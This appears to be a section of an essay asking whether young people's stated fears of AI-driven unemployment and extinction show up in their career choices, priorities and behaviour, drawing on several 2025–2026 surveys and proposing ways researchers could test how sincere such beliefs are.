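Far more young people have changed their plans because of AI and jobs. In Britain, 13% of the students and early-career people surveyed for Prospects Luminate's *AI early career fears rise* (2026) had already changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year before. The latest survey covered 710 people, so the rise may be chance. Stillman's *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (2026) gives a much higher figure from an American survey in August. Lichtenberg's *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs data on students moving between majors.

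Changing study or career plans because of AI is not evidence of AI dread. A student who switches from translation to nursing still expects a future in which people need nurses. Her switch is a sign that she sincerely believes AI threatens translation jobs, but it does not show that she is right, since people act on mistaken beliefs as readily as on true ones. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) reports that the 30 employers in the Prospects study described much smaller changes than students feared.

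A student who was equally sure that AI would cause unemployment and that it would cause extinction would still change her major only because of unemployment. She could train for a different job, but no degree would protect her from extinction. Young people's choices of major therefore don't show that they believe in unemployment and only talk about extinction.

The fullest survey at a single university comes from MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, which questioned 659 undergraduates in November 2025. Of these, 22% said AI had influenced their choice of major and 15% their choice of activities. More than 30% said it had influenced their choice of courses, and a similar share their choice of career. These figures don't separate fear from attraction, since a student who chose computer science because AI excites her would count among the 22%.

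The Tech reported no question about catastrophe. The closest was about work on AI safety or alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Just under a quarter of undergraduates were doing such work or planned to, as were about a third of those majoring in electrical engineering and computer science. That is a lot of people compared with one who dropped out, which suggests that MIT students who worry about AI mostly adjust what they study rather than drop out. But planning to get involved takes little effort, and plenty of safety work has nothing to do with extinction.

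The MIT students also failed to act on a worry that was entirely within their control. About two-thirds were "very concerned" about relying too much on AI language models, yet nearly half used them every day and around 30% a few times a week, so many of the worried students must have been using them at least a few times a week. Some may have been concerned about their classmates, but the result suggests that unchanged behaviour does not prove insincerity.

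### What 13-year-olds want to be

BBC Bitesize, the BBC's education service, questioned more than 4,500 British pupils aged 13 to 16 for its 2026 careers survey. Education Today's *BBC Bitesize Offers Solution to Teens’ AI Career Fears* (2026) reports that 36% worried that AI could take jobs from them, and 37% thought it would reduce the number of jobs. The question was about jobs in general, so the 36% weren't necessarily worried about the jobs they hoped to have. The most popular career choices were doctor, engineer and teacher.

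Wanting to be a doctor would be an odd ambition for a 15-year-old who expected AI to kill everyone by 2030, since she wouldn't finish medical school until about 2034. But teenagers had conventional ambitions long before the recent warnings. In an earlier BBC survey of 4,000 pupils of the same ages, described in Youth Employment UK's *BBC Bitesize Survey reveals the Top 10 jobs teenagers want*, the top three were engineer, teacher and doctor. Young people's preparation lags well behind the labour market in any case, according to the Open University's *Teenagers are preparing for the jobs of 25 years ago*.

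More than a third of the pupils worried about jobs, a fear that bears directly on the choice of a career, yet the list of favourite jobs hardly changed. If even that fear had no visible effect on the list, the survey couldn't have detected the effect of a fear of extinction. A 13-year-old's answer is also more a hope than a plan, as the popularity of football in the earlier survey suggests.

### Priorities that cost nothing

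In The Argument's poll of voters, described earlier, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Naming AI as an important issue takes little effort, so the difficulty of acting can't explain this gap, as it might for decisions about degrees or pensions.

Still, Jain gives no deadline for the extinction that voters thought likely, and someone who expects it in two hundred years has little reason to rank it above the price of food. In a discussion of the poll, Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. They noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain compared this with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt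 Republicans until it happened. Voters couldn't react this way after extinction, but they might after a smaller disaster.

Jain's published figures cover voters of all ages. For young people, the best substitute is Gallup's monthly open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. In July, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, and fewer than 0.5% of them, or fewer than six people, named computers or technology. After weighting, 311 of the 1,200 were aged 18 to 34, so even if all of the people who gave that answer were in this group, they would make up less than 2% of it. By comparison, 28% of the group named an economic problem.

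In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* results from March to September, 1% or less of respondents named technology. The September interviews began a week before Coxon resigned, so they can't show much about the effect of the warnings. But the environment, including climate change, was also at 1% or less each month, and that doesn't show that Americans don't believe in climate change. People can sincerely hold a belief and rarely think of it when a pollster asks about the country's problems.

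### Shallow, helpless or just gloomy

The gap between what people say about extinction and what they do has at least three possible explanations. They may hold the belief only shallowly, agreeing with it when asked but never connecting it with anything else they think. They may hold it sincerely but have nothing useful to do about it. Or they may have been expressing a mood rather than a belief, like someone who says the traffic is killing her.

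*How my students think about AI* (dvd, 2026), by an instructor at an American public university, provides some evidence that the dread reflects general anxiety. Many students raised their hands when asked whether they would personally starve to death because of economic changes caused by AI. Yet the same classes thought that AI had barely improved in three years, that rogue AI was science fiction, and that the industry was a bubble about to burst. These beliefs are hard to reconcile with expecting to starve. dvd describes the generation as prone to exaggerated despair.

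The students weren't wholly inconsistent, though. Many thought employers would replace them with AI even if it did the work badly, in which case a mediocre technology could still ruin them. They also wanted a pause in the use of AI to give people time to change careers, which is a sensible response to the danger they described. dvd was summarising discussions among students who chose to speak, and a summary can make a class look inconsistent when the conflicting views came from different students.

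Those students themselves judged people in the AI industry by whether their actions matched their stated beliefs. They argued that these people can't be sincere about extinction, because "they wouldn't build it if they think it's going to kill everyone". Evan Hubinger is a counterexample, since he puts the risk above 10% and still leads alignment research at Anthropic. He may stay because he thinks he can lower the risk more that way than by leaving, or, on a more cynical view, because of his salary. His decision to stay doesn't show which explanation is right, and researchers face the same difficulty with a student who stays at university.

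Researchers could learn more by asking the same people again. If a young person's belief is shallow, her answer should change a lot from one month to the next, and she should be surprised when someone asks how it fits with her plans for 2040. If the belief is sincere, her answer should be stable and she should have already thought about the conflict with her plans, as the people on LessWrong had. If she is expressing a mood, the fear she reports should vary with how she feels that day and lessen when a researcher asks for a percentage and a date.

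Researchers could also offer students a two-minute way to write to their representative about AI, and the same for a local issue that nobody is especially worried about. Students who sincerely feared AI but had felt helpless should accept the AI offer far more often than other students, while those with a shallow belief or a bad mood should accept it hardly more often than anyone else. The results would need to be read with some caution, since climate research has found that worried people vary widely in how much they act on their worry.

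A hypothetical loan would test belief in a near-term catastrophe more directly, because someone who expects the world to end before a debt is due should accept a higher interest rate. Suppose a student would normally be willing to borrow $1,000 for ten years at 5% interest a year, and so repay $1,629. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone first, she should be equally willing to promise $3,258, which is about 12.5% a year. Some people who tell pollsters that catastrophe is almost certain would presumably refuse those terms. Researchers would have to allow for students who accept a high rate because they are short of cash, and the loan would hardly identify anyone with moderate views, since a 10% chance of catastrophe raises the acceptable rate only from 5% to about 6.1%.
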